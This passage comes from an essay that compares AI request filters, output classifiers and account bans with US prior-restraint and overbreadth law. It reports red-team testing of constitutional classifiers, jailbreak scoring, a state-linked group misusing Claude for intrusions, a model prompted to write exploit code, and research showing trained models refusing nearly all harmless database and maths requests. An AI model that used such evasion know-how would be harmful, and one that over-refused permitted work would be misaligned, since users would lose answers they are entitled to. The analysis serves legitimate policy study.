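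Mayton's argument doesn't directly support input filters, because he was defending injunctions. He thought that administrative licensing harmed speech about as much as later punishment, and a filter is a licensing system without a hearing. But his argument does count against treating account bans as the gentler option. If a virologist asks 200 borderline questions a year, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a wrongful ban, the chance of losing the account within the year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If a filter wrongly blocked 2% of the same questions, the virologist would lose four answers. Many people would find the risk of a ban harder to accept, and would stop asking long before anyone banned them. Emerson similarly conceded in 1955 that severe penalties, ruthlessly enforced, could stop more legitimate speech than licensing.

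### What later punishment looks like for a chatbot

A developer's mildest sanction is a warning, and the most common serious one is a ban. A ban works best against people who value their account. It does little to someone who wanted one answer and already has it, or who can sign up again under another name, so a company that relies on bans will eventually want to know who its customers are.

Companies can also go to the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it sent conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others to a small team of reviewers. They could ban the account and, if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm, refer the case to law enforcement. OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Deciding which cases to refer is difficult. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia over conversations involving violence.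 Staff considered telling the police, but decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it would refer such cases more readily. A lower threshold would probably identify more people like this, but it would also send the police to many people who were writing fiction or venting.

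Courts can impose a penalty too. A user who breaks into a hospital's computers with a model's help has committed an ordinary crime, and prosecutors can charge it without any new theory about AI. A suit against a developer, such as *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, is subsequent punishment for the company. But a company that fears the next suit has good reason to block more requests, so its customers experience the penalty as a restriction in advance. Mayton read *Bantam Books* similarly, as a case about a distributor who censored himself because he feared prosecution.

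All of these sanctions require records. In principle, a filter can score and block a request without keeping a record of it or knowing who sent it. A ban requires the company to link conversations to an account, and a police report requires it to link the account to a person. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to keep conversations that its systems had flagged as violations for up to two years, and the classifier scores for up to seven. People who want to ask about an illness, a crime they witnessed or an abusive partner may hold back if they know that a company is keeping the question. The Supreme Court protected anonymous pamphlets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) partly because authors may fear retaliation, and chatbot users may have the same fear. This is perhaps the best argument for blocking in advance, because a developer that runs a narrow filter could keep less information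 about everyone, although in practice developers both filter requests and keep records.

### Points at which a system can step in

Engineers have more options than the legal choice between acting before speech and acting after it, because they can intervene at several points between a request and its consequences.

The earliest point to intervene is with a filter on the request alone. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one at Anthropic on examples that another model had written. Blocking a request at this point takes little compute, because the main model has not yet written anything, and nothing dangerous reaches the user. But the system also has the least information at this point.

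Suppose that 100 people ask how vaccine makers grow a live virus. In 95 cases the model gives a textbook overview, and in five it goes into laboratory detail that the developer's rules forbid. A filter that reads only the question must treat all 100 people alike, so it either stops 95 harmless answers or lets through five forbidden ones. A classifier that reads the answers can stop just the five. A system that has both the request and the answer can apply any rule that uses the request alone, and others too, so with a good enough classifier it should never do worse. This partly answers Blasi's complaint about judging in the abstract, because the system judges what the model wrote instead of guessing what it might write, though it still can't tell who is asking or why.

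Sharma and colleagues therefore paired their input filter with a second classifier that reads the answer as the model produces it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the classifier uses the text so far to estimate the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. During training, the researchers labelled each complete answer 1 if it was harmful and 0 if it was not, and penalised each estimate for its distance from that label. In use, the system stops the answer as soon as an estimate passes the threshold. Until then, the user sees the text appear at normal speed. The two classifiers together increased computation by 23.7%, and the system refused slightly more ordinary traffic.

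This arrangement has a weakness, because some answers make no sense without the question. "Yes, but double the second quantity" could be about bread or a nerve agent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which assesses the request and then reads the answer in batches together with the request. Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the researchers counted a serious failure whenever one method worked on more than five of them. The older system had 13 such failures in 695,000 queries, and the new one had two in 226,000.

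That is about half the older system's rate, but the numbers are small. At the older rate, about four failures would be expected in 226,000 queries, so chance could easily explain two. The two systems also guarded different models, although the team did not expect this to matter much. The time testers took to find a method that worked on all eight questions is better evidence. They found four such methods against the older system, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates, and only one against the new system, after 100 hours. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

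To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front of the better one. The cheaper classifier reads every exchange and passes anything suspicious, about 10% of traffic, to the better one to decide. It costs about a third as much to run, so the average cost per exchange is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 43% of the cost of using the better classifier on everything. Together with newer models and other engineering improvements, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier alone, with about the same rate of serious failures. In a final version, they used a probe on the main model's internal activations as the first check, much as Anthropic later did on Opus 5. This cut the cost to less than a fortieth of the exchange classifier's, and the system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

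The order of the two checks affects users as well as computing costs. When a single classifier makes the decision, each mistaken refusal denies someone an answer. When the first check can only refer a request to the second, a mistaken referral uses some computing time and perhaps causes a short wait. Developers can therefore set the first check to flag requests very readily, which they could not reasonably do with a classifier that could refuse them. For similar reasons, courts have worried less about an official who can only refer a case to a judge than about one whose own decision is final.

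A developer can also train the main model to limit what it writes. OpenAI introduced this approach, which it called safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained its earlier models to either comply or refuse, depending mostly on how harmful the request looked. This worked badly for dual-use questions. When asked in neutral language how much energy it takes to ignite fireworks, the older model o3 would give full technical detail, but it would flatly refuse an obviously malicious version of the question. In training GPT-5, OpenAI penalised answers that broke its safety rules, more heavily for more serious breaches, and rewarded the rest for being helpful. GPT-5 could then explain the general principles, leave out the figures and point the user to safety guidance.

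OpenAI reported that the method made the model safer, especially on dual-use questions, and more helpful, and that the remaining failures were less severe. It found this both when it compared GPT-5 with o3, which differed in many other ways, and in controlled experiments that changed only the safety training. It kept the method for later GPT-5 models. But OpenAI did not rely on the method alone for biology, and launched GPT-5 with a two-stage system much like Anthropic's, in which a fast classifier picked out biological content and a reasoning model then judged whether the user should see the answer.

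One outside test was less encouraging. In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and similar subjects. It judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, against 52 of GPT-4o's. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect ChatGPT's protections. The comparison also can't separate the effect of safe completions from other changes between the models. Still, it shows that a model trying to give a limited answer may reveal too much, a risk that refusing avoids.

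Training of this kind reduces the number of people who get no answer at all, which is the main drawback of blocking. However, users may not realise what the model has left out. When a filter sends a notice, users at least learn what is not allowed, but with a partial answer they learn this only if the model mentions the omission.

The last point at which a company can step in is after the conversation ends, when reviewers can look at several weeks of an account's activity and see a pattern that no single exchange would reveal. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it found, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities, but the group had already broken into a small number of its targets. When the model works with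 tools, as it did here, harm can happen during the answer, so even a classifier that checks the answer as it is written may act too late. An organisation that has lost data can at least change its passwords and rebuild its systems, but banning a user who has saved a workable method for making a pathogen only prevents them from asking more questions.

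## Deciding which harms justify blocking in advance

American courts have reserved prior restraint mainly for irreparable harms, and they have been very reluctant to accept that a particular publication would cause one.

### Near's exceptions and the Pentagon Papers

In *Near v. Minnesota*, Hughes gave examples of speech a government might stop in advance. In wartime it could prevent people from obstructing recruitment, or from publishing the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops. He also mentioned obscenity and incitements to violence or to the forcible overthrow of the government. Near's newspaper had done none of these things, so the Court didn't need the list to decide the case, and for forty years it had little occasion to say how far the wartime exception went.

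In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing material from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decision-making in Vietnam. The Nixon administration sought injunctions against the *Times* and the *Washington Post*. Seventeen days after the first article appeared, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States*. The Court's three-paragraph opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. All nine justices also wrote separate opinions, and they disagreed about how certain a court must be that publication would cause harm before blocking it.

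Hugo Black and William Douglas thought that no court could ever stop a newspaper from publishing news. William Brennan allowed one exception, for cases where the government proved that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like danger to a troopship already at sea. The government's lawyers had argued that publication "could" or "might" do damage, and Brennan thought such guesses did not justify even a temporary order while judges considered the case. Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, asked whether disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". He believed the government was right about some of the documents, but he voted against it because he could not say that disclosing any of them would meet that test.

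White was confident that publication would do substantial damage. But much of that damage had already happened, and he doubted that an injunction could prevent the rest when so many people had copies. He also said he would readily uphold criminal convictions on facts that would not justify an injunction. Thurgood Marshall relied on the fact that Congress had twice refused to make such publication a crime. John Harlan, writing for the three dissenters, wanted judges to check only that the subject fell within the President's power over foreign affairs and that the head of the department had personally judged the harm irreparable, without estimating the harm themselves.

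Lawyers usually treat Stewart's wording as the standard. Only two justices signed it, but Black, Douglas and Brennan were at least as strict, so a government that failed his test would have had a majority of five justices against it.

A developer that applied Stewart's test literally to each request would never block anything, because no single question to a chatbot will surely cause a disaster. The test is strict partly because an injunction keeps a text from every reader. A filter withholds one answer from one person, so a developer can act on less certainty than a court. Brennan's objection to claims that harm "could" or "might" follow still matters when the developer chooses which categories to block. The developer should be able to explain what harm would follow, by what steps, and why the model's help would make a difference.

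### The hydrogen bomb article

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a prior restraint of the kind the Supreme Court had refused eight years earlier. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, had commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to investigate the secrecy around nuclear weapons. Morland had taken five undergraduate science courses and had no security clearance. Over six months he toured weapons plants with official permission, interviewed employees and pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works.

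The magazine sent a draft to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts of the article were secret by law. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, and the government treated such information as secret from the moment anybody worked it out, even a journalist using public material. The officials offered to help rewrite the parts in question, the editors refused, and the government sued.

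Warren accepted that nobody could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since that takes heavy industry and a team of able scientists. He worried that it might help a medium-sized country build one faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He gave the example of French physicists who left a basic feature of the nuclear chain reaction out of an equation in the late 1930s, an error no physicist noticed for about a year. The defendants said the information was easy to obtain, but only five countries had built a hydrogen bomb in the 26 years since the first American test.

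AI developers call this kind of help uplift, meaning what a source gives a wrongdoer beyond what other sources already give. The magazine's side argued that the article gave almost none. In affidavits reproduced in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, its experts said the basic "secret" took up eleven lines of the manuscript and competent scientists could probably derive it from public sources. The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan* counted more than 25 earlier publications and broadcasts that had stated at least one of the three disputed concepts without the government acting against them. But an MIT professor had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design, and none had succeeded. Warren thought scattered facts were worth much less than a correct account of how they fit together.

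He then relied on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the mistake. If he wrongly allowed it, he might help bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. He concluded that the article was like news of troop movements and that it met Stewart's test.

It is hard to agree that the harm in *United States v. Progressive* met the Pentagon Papers standard for prior restraint. Judge Warren found that publication "could" shorten the time some countries needed to build a hydrogen bomb, but Justice Brennan had objected to that word in the Pentagon Papers case. A weapons programme finishing a few years early is also neither an immediate nor a certain harm.

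The disparity of risk has a further problem, because it compares the loss of an article with the whole harm of a nuclear war. If *p₀* is the chance of a catastrophe without the article, *p₁* the chance with it, and *H* the harm, then stopping the article prevents an expected harm of (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *H*, which may be a tiny fraction of *H*. For example, if a catastrophe would kill a million people and the article raises its chance this year from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, stopping the article saves 100 lives on average. If the article doesn't change the chance, stopping it saves nobody, however large *H* is, so judging by *H* alone would justify banning even physics textbooks.

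Warren's injunction lasted six months, and similar material kept appearing in that time. A reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, who had no contact with the magazine, wrote about thermonuclear weapons after a week in public libraries. A researcher found a detailed government report on bomb design on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials said they had declassified it by mistake, and Warren refused to lift the order. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own design in a letter to a senator, and a Madison newspaper printed it on 16 September.

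The government abandoned the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated 1 October, contains only the case details and the word "dismissed". Morland's article came out in November. No higher court ever reviewed Warren's reasoning, although Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, notes that it remains a precedent for disputes over classified information.

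The collapse does not prove that Warren was wrong in March, since Hansen's design was worse than Morland's and came out months later. But it shows that blocking one source does little once others have the information. A single company's AI filter has the same weakness. The lawsuit itself also revealed information. Scientists at a government laboratory complained that the government's court filings had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was correct. Similarly, if a very narrow filter blocked only the correct step in a dangerous method, a user could identify that step by seeing which questions it blocked.

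### Four tests for a category of requests

The sailing date of a troopship is a good model of information worth blocking. Hundreds of people may drown, and nobody can bring them back. An enemy submarine needs little more than the date to act on it, and has no easy way to learn it otherwise. A designer can ask about the same four features for any category of request:

- **Severity** is the worst outcome that could realistically follow, including how many people it would hurt.
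- **Reversibility** is how far anybody could repair the damage later. If they could, acting after the answer is a real alternative to blocking.
- **Directness** depends on what the user still has to buy, learn or do after reading the answer. Every extra step is another chance for the plan to fail or for somebody to notice it.
- **Uplift** depends on the next best source, which now usually means a weaker AI model rather than a library.

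A very severe harm can justify blocking a request even when the answer would contribute to it only indirectly. But if the answer provides no uplift, the harm is as likely with it as without it (*p₁* = *p₀*), so blocking the request prevents nothing, however severe the harm.

Anthropic has proposed something similar for judging jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's protections. It would score each one on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak scores low on the first measure if weaker models can already do the same thing. That measure would be just as useful when a developer first decides what the filter should cover.

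### Biological weapons

Warren passed on a warning from the Federation of American Scientists that genetic engineering might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody ought to publish. Biological weapons clearly meet the tests of severity and reversibility, because nobody can recall a contagious pathogen once it is spreading. They meet the directness test less clearly, because someone who gets an answer from a chatbot still needs materials, laboratory skills and time, though far less industrial capacity than a hydrogen bomb requires.

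Before Fable 5, Anthropic's filters blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When it launched the model, Anthropic said this might no longer be enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research and models had become better at real scientific work. Its example came from gene therapy, which uses harmless viruses to carry genes into cells. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, using unpublished data. Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, beat specialised protein models at this task, although Anthropic had not trained them for it. The same skill might help somebody design a dangerous virus.

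Anthropic later added that, in its assessments, Fable 5 could give malicious users abilities they could not get elsewhere. It also argued that dangerous biology often looks like ordinary research. Vaccine makers grow the pathogens they want to prevent, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A skilled wrongdoer can therefore describe a weapons project as medicine. Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests at launch because misuse might be catastrophic and its classifier could not yet draw fine distinctions. It said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

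For advanced laboratory work, this is a good argument. The gene therapy test is limited evidence, since Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in that setting. Predicting it also falls far short of making a weapon. But the possible harm is so large and hard to reverse that even modest uplift might justify a block, especially if blocked users still get an answer from a weaker model.

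The argument does not cover questions like "What is protein?", because the answers are in textbooks. Sending such questions to Opus 4.8 had almost no effect on anyone's ability to make a weapon. Blocking them can be justified for a while if the classifier is imprecise, and Anthropic narrowed the filter in August.

### Software vulnerabilities

An exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, can cause harm much more directly than a biological protocol, since an attacker can run it from anywhere within minutes. The damage ranges from a defaced website to a failed power grid, and victims can often repair some of it. The dispute over Fable 5 was mostly about uplift.

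The government's directive of June 2026 followed a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

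If so, the government had acted over help that anyone could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, not what the same technique might have found in other software. Still, the government has published nothing to contradict the result. Anthropic's new classifier is hard to justify on the same evidence, because it blocks a technique that the company says gave attackers nothing special, and it interrupts ordinary coding more often. The company may have accepted these drawbacks to get the model back online.

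Many security professionals thought the government had made things worse. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking it to lift the restrictions. Nearly 150 people signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, formerly an AI officer at the National Security Agency, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it.

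Stamos explained the objection in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said the White House had been alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a proof of concept, which is code showing that a flaw is exploitable. Attackers can use it as a blueprint, but security teams also need it to understand how to protect their systems. Only the Mythos models, he said, could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. The letter was about the government's ban, but the argument applies equally to a filter that blocks proofs of concept. SpeechMap argues more broadly that models like Fable 5 did not create the flaws in existing software and that defenders greatly outnumber attackers, so excessive caution mainly leaves flaws unfixed.

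SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes two critics of the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the ban, accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter's claims contradicted each other.

The claims are in some tension, because if Kimi K2.7 can do the same work, a blocked defender can use it instead and loses little. Low uplift weakens both the case for the block and the complaint against it. The signatories could reply that Fable 5 is better at the whole job of finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix, even if other models can do any one step. But a model that is better at the whole job is also better at finding bugs for attackers. Whether defenders gain more than attackers then depends on how fast defenders install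 the fixes. A browser maker can update most of its users within days, while a hospital may run old equipment for years.

On these tests, a designer has good reason to block requests for a complete chain of exploits against someone else's network, and little reason to block someone who wants to find and fix bugs in their own program. Proofs of concept are harder to judge. Blocking them adds very little safety where weaker models can already write them.

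### Offensive and politically contested speech

None of the classifiers Anthropic announced with Fable 5 covers offensive or political speech, and the four tests suggest that this is right. A person can write an insulting article without an AI model, so the model provides almost no uplift. Readers can reply to the article, and any worse harm depends on what they decide to do. *The Saturday Press* was antisemitic, and the Supreme Court still refused to let Minnesota suppress it in advance.

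Hughes's exception for incitement makes little difference here. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), American governments may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Drafting a speech with a chatbot usually doesn't meet that test, because there is no crowd present to act on it.

The best argument for filtering requests for campaign material is that a model could help one person send thousands of individually written threats or false messages to voters, a real increase in what that person could do. But this wouldn't be visible in a single request for a campaign leaflet and might be visible in a week of the account's activity, so reviewing accounts is a better response than blocking leaflets.

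A company may still decline to write things it finds repugnant, but it should call this a product choice, not a safety measure. The people who draw the line in political disputes usually favor one side. In Warren's reading of the Pentagon Papers case, the government gave no convincing reason for secrecy beyond possible embarrassment.

### Harm that builds up over many answers

A single answer from an AI model is rarely decisive in causing harm. In the *Progressive* case, the government argued that public facts could become dangerous once collected and combined. Judge Warren agreed, and pointed out that the physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Few people who saw the photograph could have done this, but a capable AI model can give a similar ability to anyone who asks. The defence that the information is already online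 is therefore weaker for a model's answer than for a library book, though it is still a good one if older models can combine the same facts.

A wrongdoer can also split a project into fifty questions, each of which a student might ask. A filter that judges each request separately can either block all fifty, along with the same questions from students, or let them all through. Distillation is an extreme case, because each answer may be harmless while many thousands of them together help a competitor copy the model.

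At launch, Anthropic required that all traffic on Mythos-class models be kept for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Users lose some privacy, but the company can look for these attacks without blocking every request that might be part of one. In biology, banning a user after detecting an attack may be too late, so the designer has a better reason to block some of those requests as well.

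### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Claims about uplift are often hard to contest, because the evidence for them may itself be dangerous. In 1971, White objected that a ruling for the government would give other courts little guidance, since the documents behind it would stay sealed. The editors of *The Progressive* refused security clearances, which would have bound them to secrecy. As a result, they could not attend the closed hearings, and their lawyers could not tell them what happened there. In a Minnesota Public Radio recording (MPR, 1979), the magazine's editor discusses the *Milwaukee Sentinel* article, which the magazine had submitted as evidence. The court order forbade him even to say whether the article was accurate.

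Warren decided the case on written statements, without letting either side cross-examine the other's experts. He also rejected a proposal for an independent panel, saying it would only produce more opinions. The magazine could dispute the government's technical claims mainly because Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at a government laboratory, agreed to testify for it in writing.

Anthropic's position resembles the government's in the 1979 *Progressive* case. It tests its own models, decides what counts as dangerous and can't safely publish everything it finds. But Anthropic was in the magazine's position when, according to Fortune, the government gave it a vague order and 90 minutes to comply.

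SpeechMap argues that there is no good reason to keep refusal criteria secret, because anyone can discover them by sending requests, and secrecy hides only who demanded which ones. This is right about the rules, since a list of blocked topics does little to help a wrongdoer. It is less convincing about the test results, because a record of exactly where a model helped with a pathogen might be very useful to one.

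A developer can publish which weaker models and search tools it used for comparison, and how much better the new model did, without publishing the answers. It can show the rest to cleared outside experts, including at least one who, like Kidder, is inclined to disagree. It should also repeat the comparison whenever a rival releases a similar model, because a justified block may stop preventing harm within a few months.

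## Writing the rule that the filter enforces

Once a developer has chosen which harms to block in advance, it has to describe them in words. A rule meant to stop people from making flu more contagious, for example, shouldn't also stop a nurse from asking how flu spreads. American courts have seen many laws that aimed at a real harm but described it badly, and they strike such laws down for two main reasons. A law is vague if an ordinary person can't tell in advance what it forbids, as with a ban on "annoying" remarks. A law is overbroad if it covers a substantial amount of lawful speech along with the speech it may forbid. A ban on discussing explosives would be clear but overbroad, because it would also stop mining engineers from discussing their work.

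### Vague rules

In April 1969 about 200 people marched outside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, after the principal failed to act on Black students' complaints. Police arrested 40 of them, including Richard Grayned, whose brother and sisters went to the school. A court fined him $25 for breaking a city ordinance against wilfully making, near a school, a noise or diversion that "disturbs or tends to disturb the peace or good ..." of classes. Government witnesses said hundreds of students had stopped work to watch from the windows, but defence witnesses said the only noise came from police loudspeakers.

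Justice Thurgood Marshall's majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) is still the usual starting point on vague laws. Marshall wrote that such laws trap innocent people by not giving them fair warning of what is illegal. They also leave police, judges and juries to make policy case by case, which invites them to punish people they dislike. When a vague law touches on speech, people "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they would if its boundary were clear.

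The Court still upheld the noise ordinance, though Marshall called the question close and admitted that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language". He expected the Illinois courts to read "tends to disturb" as covering only actual or imminent disruption. The city also had to show that the noise was incompatible with normal school activity, that it caused the disruption, and that the defendant acted wilfully. A year earlier, the Court had struck down a Cincinnati ordinance that barred groups from behaving in a manner "annoying" to passers-by, because what counted as annoying depended on who was passing.

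Grayned was also convicted under an ordinance that banned picketing within 150 feet of a school from half an hour before classes until half an hour after. This rule was much more exact than the noise ordinance, but the Court struck it down because it exempted labour disputes, which shows that a precise rule can still draw its line in the wrong place.

Marshall's reasons apply unevenly to an input filter. A user who gets no fair warning loses an answer but pays no fine, so the harm is smaller. However, a hospital or software company that wants to build its work around a model needs to know beforehand which requests the filter will block.

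Arbitrary enforcement takes a different form with a classifier, which gives the same text the same score whoever sends it. The arbitrary decisions come earlier, when people or other AI models use the written rule to label training examples. Suppose a rule covers any request that "could help someone attack a computer system", and the training set contains 100 requests about scanning a network for open ports, the points where a computer accepts connections. Attackers often begin with these scans, and network administrators run them routinely. If half of these examples are labelled 1, for block, and half 0, a classifier trained to minimise squared error will score them all at about 0.5, the average label.

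A threshold of 0.4 then blocks every port scan request, and a threshold of 0.6 blocks none. Whoever sets the threshold also decides what the rule means, perhaps without realizing it. At a threshold of exactly 0.5, a trivial difference in wording, such as "my network" instead of "the network", could decide whether a user gets an answer. Marshall complained that vague laws leave basic policy questions to police officers, and a vague filter rule similarly leaves them to labellers and whoever picks the threshold.

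An input filter cannot use the limits that saved the Rockford ordinance, because it must act before an answer can cause harm and cannot question the user about intent. Its rule has to rely on features of the text, such as the subject, the task, the target and the amount of detail. Vague wording is therefore a more serious fault in a filter's rule than in a statute, because later events cannot narrow the rule.

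### Overbroad rules

*Broadrick v. Oklahoma* (1973) set the modern test for overbreadth. Oklahoma barred its civil servants from helping to run a political party or working on a political campaign. Three employees of a state commission had campaigned to re-elect one of its members and asked colleagues for money. They argued that the law was too broad to enforce against anyone. Gillman, Graber and Whittington point out in *Broadrick v. Oklahoma*, an edited version of the opinions for students, that nearly everyone agreed the state could regulate what these three had done. The justices mainly disagreed about whether the three should be able to rely on the rights of other employees, who might have been afraid to wear a campaign button.

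American courts sometimes allow this, because people who stay silent out of fear never bring a case. The Court refused to allow it here, by five votes to four. Justice Byron White called striking down a whole law for overbreadth "strong medicine", since it also stops the state from punishing people it may lawfully punish. He held that the overbreadth must be real and substantial compared with the law's legitimate reach. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, complained that Oklahoma had left its key terms almost entirely undefined and that the state's five short regulations did not explain them.

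In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the overbreadth test as a ratio. Helaman Hansen had persuaded more than 450 noncitizens to pay for an "adult adoption" that he falsely said would make them citizens, taking in nearly $2 million. The charges against him included one under a law against encouraging or inducing noncitizens to live in the country illegally. A lower court had found the law overbroad because it might cover a person who told a tourist that overstaying a visa was unlikely to have serious consequences.

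The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It read "encourage" and "induce" as technical terms from criminal law, which cover only people who intend to bring about a particular illegal act. On that reading, the law mostly covered acts such as smuggling people across the border. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that a law's unconstitutional applications must be realistic, not fanciful, and that without a "lopsided ratio" of unconstitutional to lawful applications, courts should deal with them case by case. Hansen could not name one prosecution for protected speech in 70 years. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, thought the majority had rewritten the law to include limits that Congress had removed.

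A developer should accept less overbreadth in a filter than a court would in a law. Prosecutors choose their cases, so a law can be far too broad on paper and do little damage in practice, but a filter applies its rule to every request. If Oklahoma had enforced its law with a filter on state computers, the filter would have stopped every message about a campaign button. Judges also hesitate to strike down a law because guilty people would go free, whereas a developer can rewrite its rule and keep the parts that work. Judges often have to imagine how a law might apply, while a developer has records of real requests, although those records won't show the questions that people stopped asking.

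### Blocking the lawful to reach the unlawful

Some defenders of a broad rule admit that it covers harmless speech but say that nobody can separate the harmless from the harmful. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Congress had extended the ban on child pornography to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, even if it was computer-generated or came from a film in which an adult played a teenager. Justice Anthony Kennedy noted that the law might reach versions of *Romeo and Juliet*.

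The government argued, among other things, that experts might not be able to tell computer-generated images from photographs of real abuse, so it had to ban both. Kennedy replied that this got the First Amendment backwards, because the government may not suppress legal speech to stop illegal speech, and speech does not lose protection by resembling something illegal.

Anthropic similarly defends its biology filter by pointing out that dangerous research can closely resemble ordinary research. Under Kennedy's principle, this would not be enough to justify a law that sent people to prison. But a virologist whom Fable 5 blocks loses one answer and gets another from a weaker model. Kennedy also relied on the state's power to punish the abuse itself, but punishing whoever caused an epidemic would do little to remedy it.

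Justice Clarence Thomas's separate opinion is more useful to a designer. He agreed that the law was invalid, because the government could not point to a defendant who had escaped conviction by claiming the images were computer-generated. But he thought that if technology ever made real cases impossible to prove, Congress might be able to regulate a narrow category of lawful images. By the same reasoning, a developer should block harmless lookalikes only where it has tested its classifier and found that it cannot separate them from dangerous requests, and should test again whenever the classifier improves.

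### Harmless words that trigger refusals

A filter can block too much even when its written rule is narrow, because the classifier learns from examples and may pick up the wrong features. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens in models trained to refuse. One of its harmful examples asks for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as customers. Most of the wording is innocent, including "Can you help me" and the idea of creating a video. A model that sees many such examples paired with refusals may learn to refuse the innocent parts too, which the researchers call refusal triggers.

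To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests to remove the harm and keep everything else. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally. A version of Llama 3 without its usual safeguards refused 3.6% of these rewritten requests before safety training. It refused all of the rewritten requests after training only on harmful requests and refusals, and 71% when the training also included ordinary requests with helpful answers. The rate fell to 45% for loose paraphrases that dropped details such as the filing cabinet, which suggests that the model was reacting to similarity with its training examples.

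The team then compared two sets of harmless training examples. One was a general collection of about 22,000 instructions. The other had only 248, which the team built from the refusal triggers to closely resemble the harmful requests.

| Llama 3, share of requests | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database code requests refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
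| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SorryBench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Xue and colleagues suggest that the database result comes from words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute", which sound dangerous in a request about hacking but are ordinary terms in SQL, the language used to query databases. That can't be the whole explanation, since the model also refused nearly all the school maths problems, which rarely contain such words. The drawback of the matched examples was that the model refused fewer harmful requests. It also still refused more than half of the harmless requests that only sounded harmful.

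The experiment used small models and a crude measure of refusals, which counted phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". The researchers also trained the models themselves to refuse, rather than testing separate classifiers like Fable 5's. But a classifier that learns from harmful requests about viruses and harmless requests about cooking could easily reach a good score by flagging the word "virus". To prevent this, its developers need harmless examples as close as possible to the forbidden ones. They can write those examples only if the rule specifies what is allowed near the line as well as what is forbidden.

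### Fable 5's cybersecurity rule

After Fable 5 came back online in July 2026, Anthropic published a description of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. The description sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware or other malware, evading antivirus software, sabotaging power or water systems, taking stolen data off a victim's computers | Block |
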